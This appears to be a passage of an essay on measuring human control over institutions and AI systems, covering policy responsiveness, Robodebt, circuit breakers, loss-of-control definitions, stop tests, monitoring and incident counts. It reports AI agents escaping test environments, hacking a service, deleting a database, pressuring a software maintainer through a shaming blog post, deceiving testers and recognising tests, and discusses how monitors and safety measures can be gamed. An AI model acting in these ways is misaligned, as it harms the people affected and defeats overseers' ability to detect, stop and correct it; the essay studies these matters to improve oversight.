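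If they are right, average citizens have very little control over federal policy, because control means bringing about something that wouldn't have happened anyway. But the model explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, and it has to separate the influence of two groups whose views are very similar. Before correction for measurement error, the correlation between middle-income and affluent support is 0.94, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Bashir (2015) argued in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* that the test is prone to underestimating the influence of people with middle incomes.

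Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, took a simpler approach to the same data and counted how often each income group got its way. Majorities of the two groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals, or 89.6%. On the other 185, the rich got their way 98 times (53%) and the middle-income group 87 times (47%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper also counts getting a change separately from blocking one.

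| When the two groups disagreed | Got a change it favoured | Saw a change it opposed fail |
|---|---|---|
| Middle incomes | 20 of 78 (26%) | 67 of 107 (63%) |
| Rich | 40 of 107 (37%) | 58 of 78 (74%) |

Both groups did much better at keeping things as they were. Some of these proposals would have failed whatever either group thought, so the right-hand column overstates the groups' power to block change. The poor did worse than either group. According to the University of Michigan's CPS Blog, proposals that only the poor favoured passed 18.6% of the time, less often than proposals that no income group favoured (23.8%).

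Counting wins doesn't show who caused them, though. If the government listened only to the rich on most questions and decided the rest at random, the middle could still win often. The newest criticism, *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026), addresses causes more directly. In earlier work, Gilens tried to separate the groups by looking only at proposals on which their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns argues that this produced Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears in the combined data.

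Some invented figures show how this could happen:

| Proposals | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich more favourable | 30% | 50% | 35% |
| Rich more favourable | 50% | 70% | 45% |
| Poor more favourable | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| Poor more favourable | 70% | 50% | 35% |

Within each pair, the chance of adoption is 10 points higher when support among the poor is 20 points higher. With all four rows combined, the chance averages 35% whether 30%, 50% or 70% of the poor are in favour, so their views appear not to matter. These figures would fit a government that listens only to the rich, but they would equally fit one that listens to both groups if the proposals the rich prefer are 10 points more likely to pass for some other reason.

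Enns accepts that this kind of data can't show which income group the government responds to, but he finds that policy follows the preferences of the public as a whole, even after accounting for interest groups. He also points out that the "affluent" in the data are hardly an elite. Their family income in 2022 was about $155,000, which two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together, so the data can't measure the influence of billionaires. WEALTHPOL's *What Do We Know About the Link Between Affluence and Political Responsiveness?* compares 25 studies, most of which find that governments respond more to richer people, though the results vary widely.

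Without separating the groups, when 80% of the public favoured a change, the government made it within four years about 43% of the time, and narrow majorities succeeded about 30% of the time. Gilens and Page attribute these rates partly to the American system of separate powers, which makes laws hard to pass. As a baseline, 43% is well above zero but far short of reliable steering. The figure covers only questions that pollsters thought worth asking, so it is weak evidence about the many smaller decisions that officials make every day.

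### Police patrols and fire alarms

Legislators can't watch all those decisions. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz disputed the view among political scientists that the rarity of congressional inspections showed Congress had given up on controlling the bureaucracy. They described two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work through hearings, audits or field visits, looking for violations of Congress's aims. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups access to information, a right to challenge decisions and someone to complain to, and steps in when they report a problem.

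McCubbins and Schwartz argued that politicians have good reasons to prefer alarms. Patrols use much of their time on offices where nothing is wrong, and they may miss violations outside their sample. With alarms, other people do most of the searching, and a politician who fixes a voter's problem gets the credit. Complaints can also show what a vague law should have said, because they raise cases its drafters hadn't considered.

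Their argument was theoretical, and they didn't measure how often either method changed what an agency did. The political scientist Joel Aberbach later found that congressional committees had greatly increased their active oversight by the early 1980s, so patrols were more common than the theory suggested. A more serious problem is that alarms work better for people who know that something is wrong and can afford to pursue it. A trade association can hire a lawyer to contest one bad ruling, but somebody who has just lost a job may pay a mistaken bill because it looks official.

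### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme sent many such bills. The government wanted to recover welfare payments from people who had under-reported their income. Its software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she received benefits. The software would average her earnings to A$1,000 a fortnight across the year. She would then appear to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, and she would have to find old payslips to prove otherwise. By late 2016 the system was sending about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many as staff had previously handled in a year.

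| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers advise that the method would not comply with the law |
| July 2015 | The scheme starts as a pilot |
| September 2016 | The automated version starts on a large scale |
| March 2017 | A tribunal member rules that averaging alone can't establish a debt |
| April 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman criticises the scheme's fairness but doesn't find it unlawful |
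| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averaging alone is not a lawful basis for debts |
| November 2019 | The government stops relying on averaging alone, and the Federal Court declares one such debt invalid |
| May 2020 | The government announces refunds |
| June 2021 | The Federal Court approves a class-action settlement |
| July 2023 | A royal commission publishes its report |
| September 2025 | The government agrees to pay a further A$475 million in compensation |

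The scheme ran for more than four years, including 32 months after the first tribunal ruling. When the Federal Court approved the 2021 settlement, it found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation to the refunds. The royal commission heard from the mothers of young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

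Recipients campaigned online against the scheme, journalists reported their stories, and a Senate committee recommended suspending it in 2017. But the tribunal's rulings at that level were private, and the department neither appealed against them nor changed its method, so each ruling helped only the person who had complained. When Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, took up the case of a nurse named Madeleine Masterton in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero before the court could rule on it, which helped it avoid correcting other people's debts. Legal Aid then brought a second case, for Deanna Amato, which forced the government to concede.

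The Ombudsman's inquiry was closer to a patrol, but it also failed. An inspector who depends on an agency for evidence learns only what the agency chooses to reveal, and the royal commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman about the legal advice.

### Different abilities, different speeds

| | Stopping | Steering | Correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share trading | Five seconds' pause in 2010, and halts within about a minute in 2020 | No reliable way to choose the level of prices | Cancelled trades within about a day, new market-wide rules after two years |
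| American federal policy | Proposals fail more often than they pass | 43% success within four years for an 80% majority | Not measured |
| Robodebt | About two months after the Solicitor-General's advice, 32 months after the first tribunal ruling | Ministers got the letters they wanted, but had to return the money | Refunds from 2020, and more compensation agreed in 2025 |

People may be able to stop a system quickly without being able to steer it well or correct it quickly. The exchanges could halt trading almost at once because they had agreed on the trigger beforehand, owned the trading systems, and could restart trading 15 minutes later with little harm. They could do this without knowing why prices were falling, but that knowledge was needed to write better rules.

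Robodebt was slow to stop for a different reason. The government never lost the ability to stop it, since ministers could have ended the scheme with an announcement on any day of those four years. But the people who wanted it stopped didn't have that power and had to go through tribunals and courts. Anyone measuring how long a stop takes therefore has to specify whether they are counting from the first complaint or from the order to stop.

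The cases also suggest that people's control over institutions is too uneven to summarize with an average. Even a majority of 80% can fail to get a new law, yet one woman with a good lawyer ended a national scheme.

### Faster systems and systems that resist

These figures may make correction look easier than it usually is. They come from two rich democracies with independent courts and a free press, and they cover only failures that people eventually discovered.

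Markets and bureaucracies are a poorer guide to AI systems that act much faster. Robodebt produced about 470,000 wrongful debts. A system making 20,000 such decisions an hour would reach that number in a day, before most people had opened their letters, but finding and repaying the victims could still take years. A circuit breaker can stop a fast system only if someone has chosen in advance what should trigger it. Software can detect a falling share index easily, but it has difficulty detecting a wrong decision about somebody's benefits. Proposals for AI circuit breakers therefore need a trigger that can be measured as reliably as a share index.

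There is even less evidence here about systems that resist. Investors may rush to sell before a halt, but the market doesn't hide its prices from the exchange or copy itself to another one when trading stops. Robodebt's software never tried to keep running, and all the resistance came from officials. They had legal duties, could be questioned under oath and eventually had to obey a court, but overcoming their resistance still took almost three years. An AI system that concealed evidence or evaded a shutdown might not respond to any of those pressures, and its operators might defend it for the same reasons that officials defended Robodebt.

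## Which definitions support safeguards that can be tested

Stock exchanges can use circuit breakers because traders and regulators agree on what counts as a 7% fall and what happens after one. A similar safeguard for AI would require an equally clear definition of lost control, and few published definitions are clear enough.

Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent order its medicines. The hospital first has to name who holds control, such as the pharmacist on duty, because a rule that "humans" must stay in control makes no one in particular responsible. It also needs a quantity that someone can observe, such as the time between the pharmacist's order to stop and the agent's last purchase. It should record that time before the agent gets real money to spend, so that later measurements can be compared with a baseline. It should also fix the threshold in advance, because a manager who has already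 seen a result of nine minutes may decide that ten is acceptable. The threshold has to leave time to act, so if a wrong order becomes final after three minutes, a limit of five is too long. Finally, the measure should be hard to manipulate, since staff could get a misleadingly short stopping time by testing only when the agent is idle.

The need for time to act is easy to overlook because control can weaken long before it fails. In *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues point out that slight damage can make a feedback system such as an aircraft fragile, and that this fragility tends to go unnoticed until a minor disturbance makes the system unstable. Similarly, a pharmacist who no longer remembers what a normal order looks like might manage for months, until a flu outbreak makes every order unusual.

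### Scoring the main definitions

A definition by Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) comes close to meeting all six requirements. Their paper, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studies AI coding agents used inside the company that develops them. It counts control as lost when people at the company can no longer reliably "constrain, audit, reverse, or halt" the changes that AI makes in time to prevent serious harm.

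In this table, "partly" means that a definition points to the item but leaves someone else to fill it in.

| Definition of lost control | Named holder | Observable quantity | Value recorded beforehand | Fixed threshold | Time left to act | Hard to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chin and colleagues: people can't reliably achieve attainable goals | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly |
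| 2026 International AI Safety Report: regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| EU Code of Practice: people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| *The Loss of Control Playbook*: damage above $1.4 billion | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues: the operator can't prevent, contain or reverse unwanted outcomes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
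| California's reporting rule: loss of control that injures someone | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill: almost any departure from instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Barrett and colleagues: a system operates outside its written safety constraints | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Carlucci and colleagues: people can't constrain, audit, reverse or halt changes in time | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
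| Kulveit and colleagues: people can't command resources or influence outcomes | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly |

These scores are judgements, and a reader could reasonably change several of them by a grade. Meeting the requirements makes a definition checkable, but the definition may still cover unimportant failures. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill scores best, meeting five of the six requirements, yet it covers a spam filter that deletes the wrong email.

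No definition gets a "yes" for being hard to game. In nearly every case, the organisation under assessment writes the rules, runs the tests or supplies the evidence. An operator can avoid breaching its safety constraints by writing loose ones, and a company that sets its own risk tiers can set them leniently. An outside inspector who chose when to test and held a dated copy of the rules would prevent some of this.

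Carlucci and colleagues' definition is probably the best starting point for a single system. It lacks a recorded starting value and a figure for "reliably", but a company could supply both. Each of its four verbs also suggests something to measure.

### Three hundred stop tests

Halting is the simplest ability to test. Suppose a developer orders its agent to stop 300 times, and each time the agent stops within the limit. The true failure rate could still be above zero, since a rare fault might not show up in 300 attempts. To find out how high the rate could plausibly be, the developer looks for the failure rate *p* at which a clean run of 300 would happen only 5% of the time:

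(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.0099

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%, using a statistical shortcut called the "rule of three", which divides 3 by the number of clean tests. At that rate, a company that gave 1,000 stop commands in real use should expect about 10 to fail. The true rate may be much lower, but the tests can't rule out 1%.

If one of the 300 tests had failed, the bound would rise to about 1.6%, and the developer would need roughly 470 tests in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1%. Showing that fewer than one command in 10,000 fails would take about 30,000 tests without a failure. A developer can automate that many tests but can't easily stage 30,000 emergencies with real staff.

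The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose the developer tested its agent only on short tasks, but a tenth of real stop commands arrive during long tasks, when the agent fails to stop a fifth of the time. In 1,000 real commands, those long tasks alone would produce 20 failures, twice as many as the bound seemed to allow. Repeating one easy test 300 times has the same weakness, because it reveals little more than running it once. A model that recognises a test could also behave better in it than in real use.

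An average stopping time can hide a very slow stop. If 299 stops take five seconds each and one takes 50 minutes, the average is about 15 seconds. A developer should instead report how many stops exceeded the time limit and how long the slowest took.

### Measures for auditing, reversing and constraining

The delay in stopping an agent runs from its first harmful action to an alert, then to a human decision, and then to the stop. Carlucci and colleagues report that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents had a review delay of 30 minutes. An agent that acted every five seconds would take 360 actions in that time, even if the stop command worked in a second.

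Auditing needs at least two figures: the share of actions that a monitor sees and the share that a person reviews. The gap between them can be large. OpenAI's automated monitors covered about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, according to Carlucci and colleagues, while human reviewers at Anthropic read roughly thirty summaries a week. Automated monitoring is the only practical way to cover so much work, but neither figure measures how often the monitoring catches a violation. A developer could measure this by planting 100 known violations in the logs and counting how many the monitors and reviewers detect.

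This test has become more important. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses "monitorability" for how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) covers properties that AISI had been tracking in models before their release. It reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers do not understand their limits well.

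A company could therefore keep monitoring 99.9% of its traffic while its monitors caught less each year. It would have to repeat the planted-violation test with every new model, and even then the test would only cover kinds of misbehaviour that somebody had thought to plant. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) makes a related criticism of the AI companies, which quickly tightened their test environments after agents broke out of them in the summer. She argues that people's ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind what the models can do, and that nobody can contain a loss of control they haven't detected.

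A company can test reversibility by measuring the share of an agent's actions that staff could undo within, say, an hour. The agent that deleted a production database might have scored very well before the deletion, because nearly everything a coding agent does is easy to undo. Even if 98% of actions are reversible, the company needs to list the kinds of action in the other 2% and require a person's approval for each kind. Staff should also practise restoring from a backup to check that they can undo the actions counted as reversible.

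Breaches of authorised scope are the natural measure for constraining, and a company can count them per million actions without waiting for harm. A company could cheat by widening the scope, as the council in the invented city could. The scope can also widen innocently, when a busy engineer grants one exception after another. Carlucci and colleagues therefore suggest tracking the number and age of exceptions. An inspector would learn much more from a report of 12 breaches and 400 new exceptions than from a report of the 12 breaches alone.

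Publishing such figures in full could help an attacker, or a model that has learned to look for gaps in its monitoring. Carlucci and colleagues propose that companies publish summaries and share the details confidentially with an auditor, such as a national AI safety institute.

### How STPA turns "control" into things to check

A company that thinks of measures like these one at a time will probably miss some. Barrett and colleagues recommend a more systematic method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers in aviation and other dangerous industries have used for years. STPA takes the same approach as STAMP, in which safety depends on keeping a system within written constraints.

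Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent, then identify hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses. They restate each hazard as a constraint that rules it out. Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who gives orders to whom and what information comes back. For every order in the diagram, they ask how it could cause harm by being absent, wrong, badly timed or cut short. Last, they work out what could cause each of those failures.

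Carlucci and colleagues applied the method to an imaginary but typical AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. Their diagram has three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the AI coding agent. The agent is a controller because it changes the company's code, but it is also controlled because it takes instructions from the other two.

One of their hazards is that the company's safeguards don't match what the deployed model can do. Reversing it gives the constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the model's abilities. Another constraint is that if they don't, the company must detect the mismatch, then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to work those safeguards can handle.

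One order in the diagram is the safety team's command to shut down a running copy of the agent. This command could fail by coming after the agent has already done harm. Carlucci and colleagues give two ways this might happen. The team may see the need to act but have to wait for the company's decision procedure, or the warning may sit in a queue before it reaches them. In both cases, the switch and every other component work perfectly. Testing the switch would not reveal the problem, but an inspector could find it by timing how long a warning takes to reach the team and how long the team takes to decide.

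The method also shows which responsibilities nobody has been assigned. Carlucci and colleagues combined companies' published safety frameworks and enacted law into one description of how a typical developer is run, then used a related technique to look for gaps in it. They found that the public record identifies someone who may expand a model's deployment early, but nobody who may cut it back. It also doesn't specify who has the authority to pause or restrict a model. The companies may well have such people, but outsiders can't check.

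A third technique, FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), examines how ordinary work can weaken a well-designed structure. Permission exceptions accumulate, staff remove alert rules that never catch anything, and the same number of reviewers face more and more code. Each change is reasonable but reduces control. When a company replaces its model, the monitors are still tuned to the old one, and the 300 stop tests would also be out of date.

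These findings are hypotheses, because Carlucci and colleagues had no access to a company's operations and didn't confirm that any of the problems exist. They say that other analysts might draw the diagram differently, and they used a language model to suggest many of the ways an order could fail. Their work is better evidence that the method produces testable questions than of how well AI companies are doing.

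STPA also needs a controller. Barrett and colleagues limited their framework to a simple arrangement and didn't fully address groups of AI agents, systems that modify their own training, or systems with no single controller. Because an economy has no single controller, analysts can't yet use the framework to study people's control over an economy.

### What laboratory evidence can support

Most research on loss of control tests the models rather than the people and procedures around them. In October 2026 Uuk and colleagues assessed how good this evidence is. They used published accounts of how AI might escape control to identify eight properties that would help a model do so: agency, autonomous replication, goal misgeneralisation, persuasion, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how developers score a model), self-preservation, situational awareness (knowing what it is and what situation it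 is in) and strategic deception. They then examined 19 studies of these properties.

Three of the researchers rated each study on three questions: whether it measured the property it was meant to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its result would hold outside the experiment (external validity). Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 ratings on each question.

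| Verdict | Properties |
|---|---|
| Weakly plausible | Agency, goal misgeneralisation, persuasion, reward hacking, self-preservation, strategic deception |
| Speculative | Autonomous replication |
| Weakly implausible | Situational awareness |

Uuk and colleagues conclude overall that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible". This describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control, so the risk could be high even though the studies are weak. Strategic deception has the broadest support, with four of its seven assessments weakly in favour. But most of the experiments prompted or strongly guided the model towards deception, so it's unclear whether it would deceive anyone unprompted.

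External validity was the most common weakness, and none of the 25 ratings reached the top mark for it. Better experiments could partly fix this, but Uuk and colleagues doubt that they could fix it completely. A responsible researcher can't release a model onto the internet to test whether anyone can remove it.

The verdict on situational awareness is the least secure. It becomes "highly implausible" under stricter scoring and could become "weakly plausible" under more generous scoring. It is also out of date, because the studies cover models available up to the middle of 2025, and newer models recognise tests often enough to cause practical problems for testers. The review doesn't include the OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. That is a different kind of evidence because it happened in the real world, though a single escape doesn't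 show how often escapes happen.

Uuk and colleagues' definition concerns what developers can do, but their evidence concerns only the model. They deliberately set safeguards aside and asked what the models could do. Studying what developers can do would require the stop tests and planted violations that companies could run now.

### Why incident counts are hard to interpret

Studying incidents from everyday use avoids the problem of artificial experiments. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs a Loss of Control Observatory that searches the social network X for such incidents. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how the Observatory collected about 3.4 million posts that mentioned AI and contained a screenshot or a link to a conversation. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of them, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the rest from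 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour. After merging duplicates, the Observatory had 698 incidents that scored at least 5.

Incidents rose from 65 between 12 October and 12 November 2025 to 319 between 9 February and 12 March 2026, an increase by a factor of 4.9. Between the same periods, posts that passed the first filter increased only by a factor of 1.7, and posts that expressed a negative reaction to AI by a factor of 1.3. The rise in incidents is therefore unlikely to come only from people complaining more about AI.

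The increase in posted incidents could still come from people using AI more. Suppose 65 of every million sessions with an AI agent lead to a posted incident. If people ran a million sessions in the first month and 4.9 million in the last, the count would rise from 65 to about 319 without any change in how the agents behave. Neither of the comparisons with other posts rules this out, because people can use agents far more without talking about them proportionately more. The number of agents was growing fast in early 2026. More capable agents also get longer tasks and wider permissions, so each session has more chances to go wrong.

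The later figures don't form a steady trend either. *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, puts the observatory's count for July 2026 at over 300, nearly double June's. If the method stayed the same, July's count was roughly level with that for the month to 12 March, and the count must have fallen in between.

The count probably misses most incidents. Eastern Eye (2026) reports that the observatory had recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, mostly from software developers, and that it counts an incident only if someone notices it, thinks it significant and posts it on X. A nurse whose hospital software ignored an instruction is much less likely than a developer to post about it. This method also can't count the worst incidents for control, in which an agent successfully hides what it did.

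The total also depends heavily on the cutoff score. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counts, and only 30 scored 7 or more. If Claude had scored slightly more strictly, most of the incidents would not have counted. Its scores agreed well with those of two human experts, slightly better than the experts agreed with each other, but that comparison used only 52 posts.

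The highest-scoring incident involved an agent that offered a code change to matplotlib, a popular software library. After Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer who maintains the library, rejected the change, the agent published a blog post shaming him. The post harmed Shambaugh and was an attempt to pressure him into giving up a decision, but he kept the power to refuse. There is also no report that the agent's owner tried and failed to stop it. The observatory's incidents are mainly cases in which AI systems departed from what people wanted. They are useful early warnings, but they would be evidence about control only if each report also recorded whether anyone tried to intervene and how long the intervention took.

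Another approach is to look at the kinds of incidents occurring. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* places the escapes of summer 2026 at Level 2 on the institute's six-level warning scale because several worrying behaviours appeared together. Increased AI use doesn't change the fact that these behaviours occurred. But one route to Level 3 is for such signs to become more frequent, and judging that requires knowing how much people are using AI. Developers know how many sessions their agents run and could publish incidents per million sessions.

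### Measuring control over a society

A company can soon record a baseline for human control over a single AI system, but people's control over a society is harder to measure because there is no agreed baseline for comparison.

The most intuitive proposal is to track the share of consequential decisions that humans make. In the invented city, that share is 60 out of 100. Kulveit and colleagues suggest something similar for large companies. But someone has to decide what counts as one decision. If the city split ten of its human decisions into five parts each, humans would make 100 decisions out of 140, and their share would rise from 60% to 71% even though they had not taken over any new decisions.

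Someone also has to define what counts as a human decision. An official who signs 200 AI-drafted decisions in an hour spends an average of 18 seconds on each. How often she changes the drafts is weak evidence of how carefully she reviews them, because a low rate could mean that the drafts are good or that she isn't reading them. As with monitors, an auditor could plant mistakes in some drafts and see how many she catches.

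Computer scientists have a formal measure that avoids counting decisions. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed it in 2005 under the name *empowerment*:

empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing actions *A*, of *I*(*A*; *S*)

Here *S* is the state the person later observes, and *I* is mutual information, which measures in bits how much the action determines that state. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the person can bring about. A council that can choose among four budgets, and gets the one it chooses, has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If AI agents then adjust the spending so that all four votes lead to the same result, the council has 0 bits, even though it still meets and votes. The measure is good at detecting procedures like this that no longer affect the result.

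Measuring control in bits does not reflect how much each choice matters. Choosing among 1,024 colours for a park bench counts as 10 bits, while a yes-or-no vote on closing the hospital counts as only 1. Researchers could give important outcomes more weight, but they would have to agree on the weights. They would also need a model of what follows from each action, which is feasible for a small simulated world but far from feasible for a country.

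*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, analysed 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Claude for signs that a conversation could lead someone to believe something false, adopt a value judgement that wasn't really their own, or act against their own values. Severe forms appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations and were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. Such patterns had also become more common over time.

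One in a thousand is a low rate, but it would mean 100,000 conversations a day in a service with 100 million. Whether that represents a loss of control depends on what would have influenced people otherwise. They might have taken worse advice from a friend or a website, and the study has no comparison group to measure the influence of those sources. It also measured the potential for harm within a conversation, so it couldn't establish what most people did afterward. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them, so a company that measured people's control by their satisfaction could game the measure by reducing their control.

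None of these measures has an agreed baseline, for the same reasons that the invented city's figures could be disputed. Few institutions kept the necessary records before AI arrived, nobody can observe what would have happened without it, and how much control people should have is a political question.

A government could still create a good baseline for measuring later changes. If it plans to introduce AI agents in 40 benefits offices, it could choose 20 at random to go first, and a year later ask staff in all 40 to judge the same 50 cases without help. The difference between the two groups would be a direct estimate of how much skill staff had lost through using the agents. The trials in which people solved fewer fraction problems after losing an AI assistant compared individuals in the same way. This method only works while some offices don't yet have the agents, and it can't be used for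 a whole country, because there is no identical country to compare it with.

### Whether the tests miss what matters most

One objection to testable definitions is that the losses that are easiest to measure matter least. People worried about AI mainly fear a permanent loss of humanity's influence over its future, not an agent that takes eleven minutes to stop. A permanent loss can happen only once, so it has no failure rate. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that there has never been a catastrophic loss of control from which to calculate one. Good test results could also reassure a regulator who receives them every month, who may then no longer look for other problems.

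The objection is right that a pass is weak evidence. An agent that stops 300 times out of 300 may be cooperating, and the result shows little about a far more capable system that had reasons to resist. A failure is much more informative, because a company that can't stop a cooperative agent within ten minutes has no reason to expect it could stop a hostile one. The tests are therefore better grounds for refusing permission than for granting it, and a regulator could use them that way without claiming that a company that passes is safe.

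Testability alone is also not a good reason to choose a definition. The safety report's definition scores badly in the table, but it describes what people want to avoid much better than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill does. A broad definition can explain why a safeguard is needed, while narrower measures determine when it takes effect. Similarly, engineers at a nuclear plant know the cooling pumps must work without having to cause a meltdown.

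The objection is hardest to answer for slow losses, because every system may pass its tests while people forget how to manage without it. But some of this can be tested too. Each year the invented city could choose one of the 40 matters its agents decide and have officials decide it without them for a month. The choice would have to be random, because a council that knew it in advance would keep only the clerks for that matter trained. Residents might get slower and worse decisions that month, and the exercise would not test whether humanity could act together. But the council would learn which decisions it could still take back, while some of the people who used to make them were still around to teach the others.
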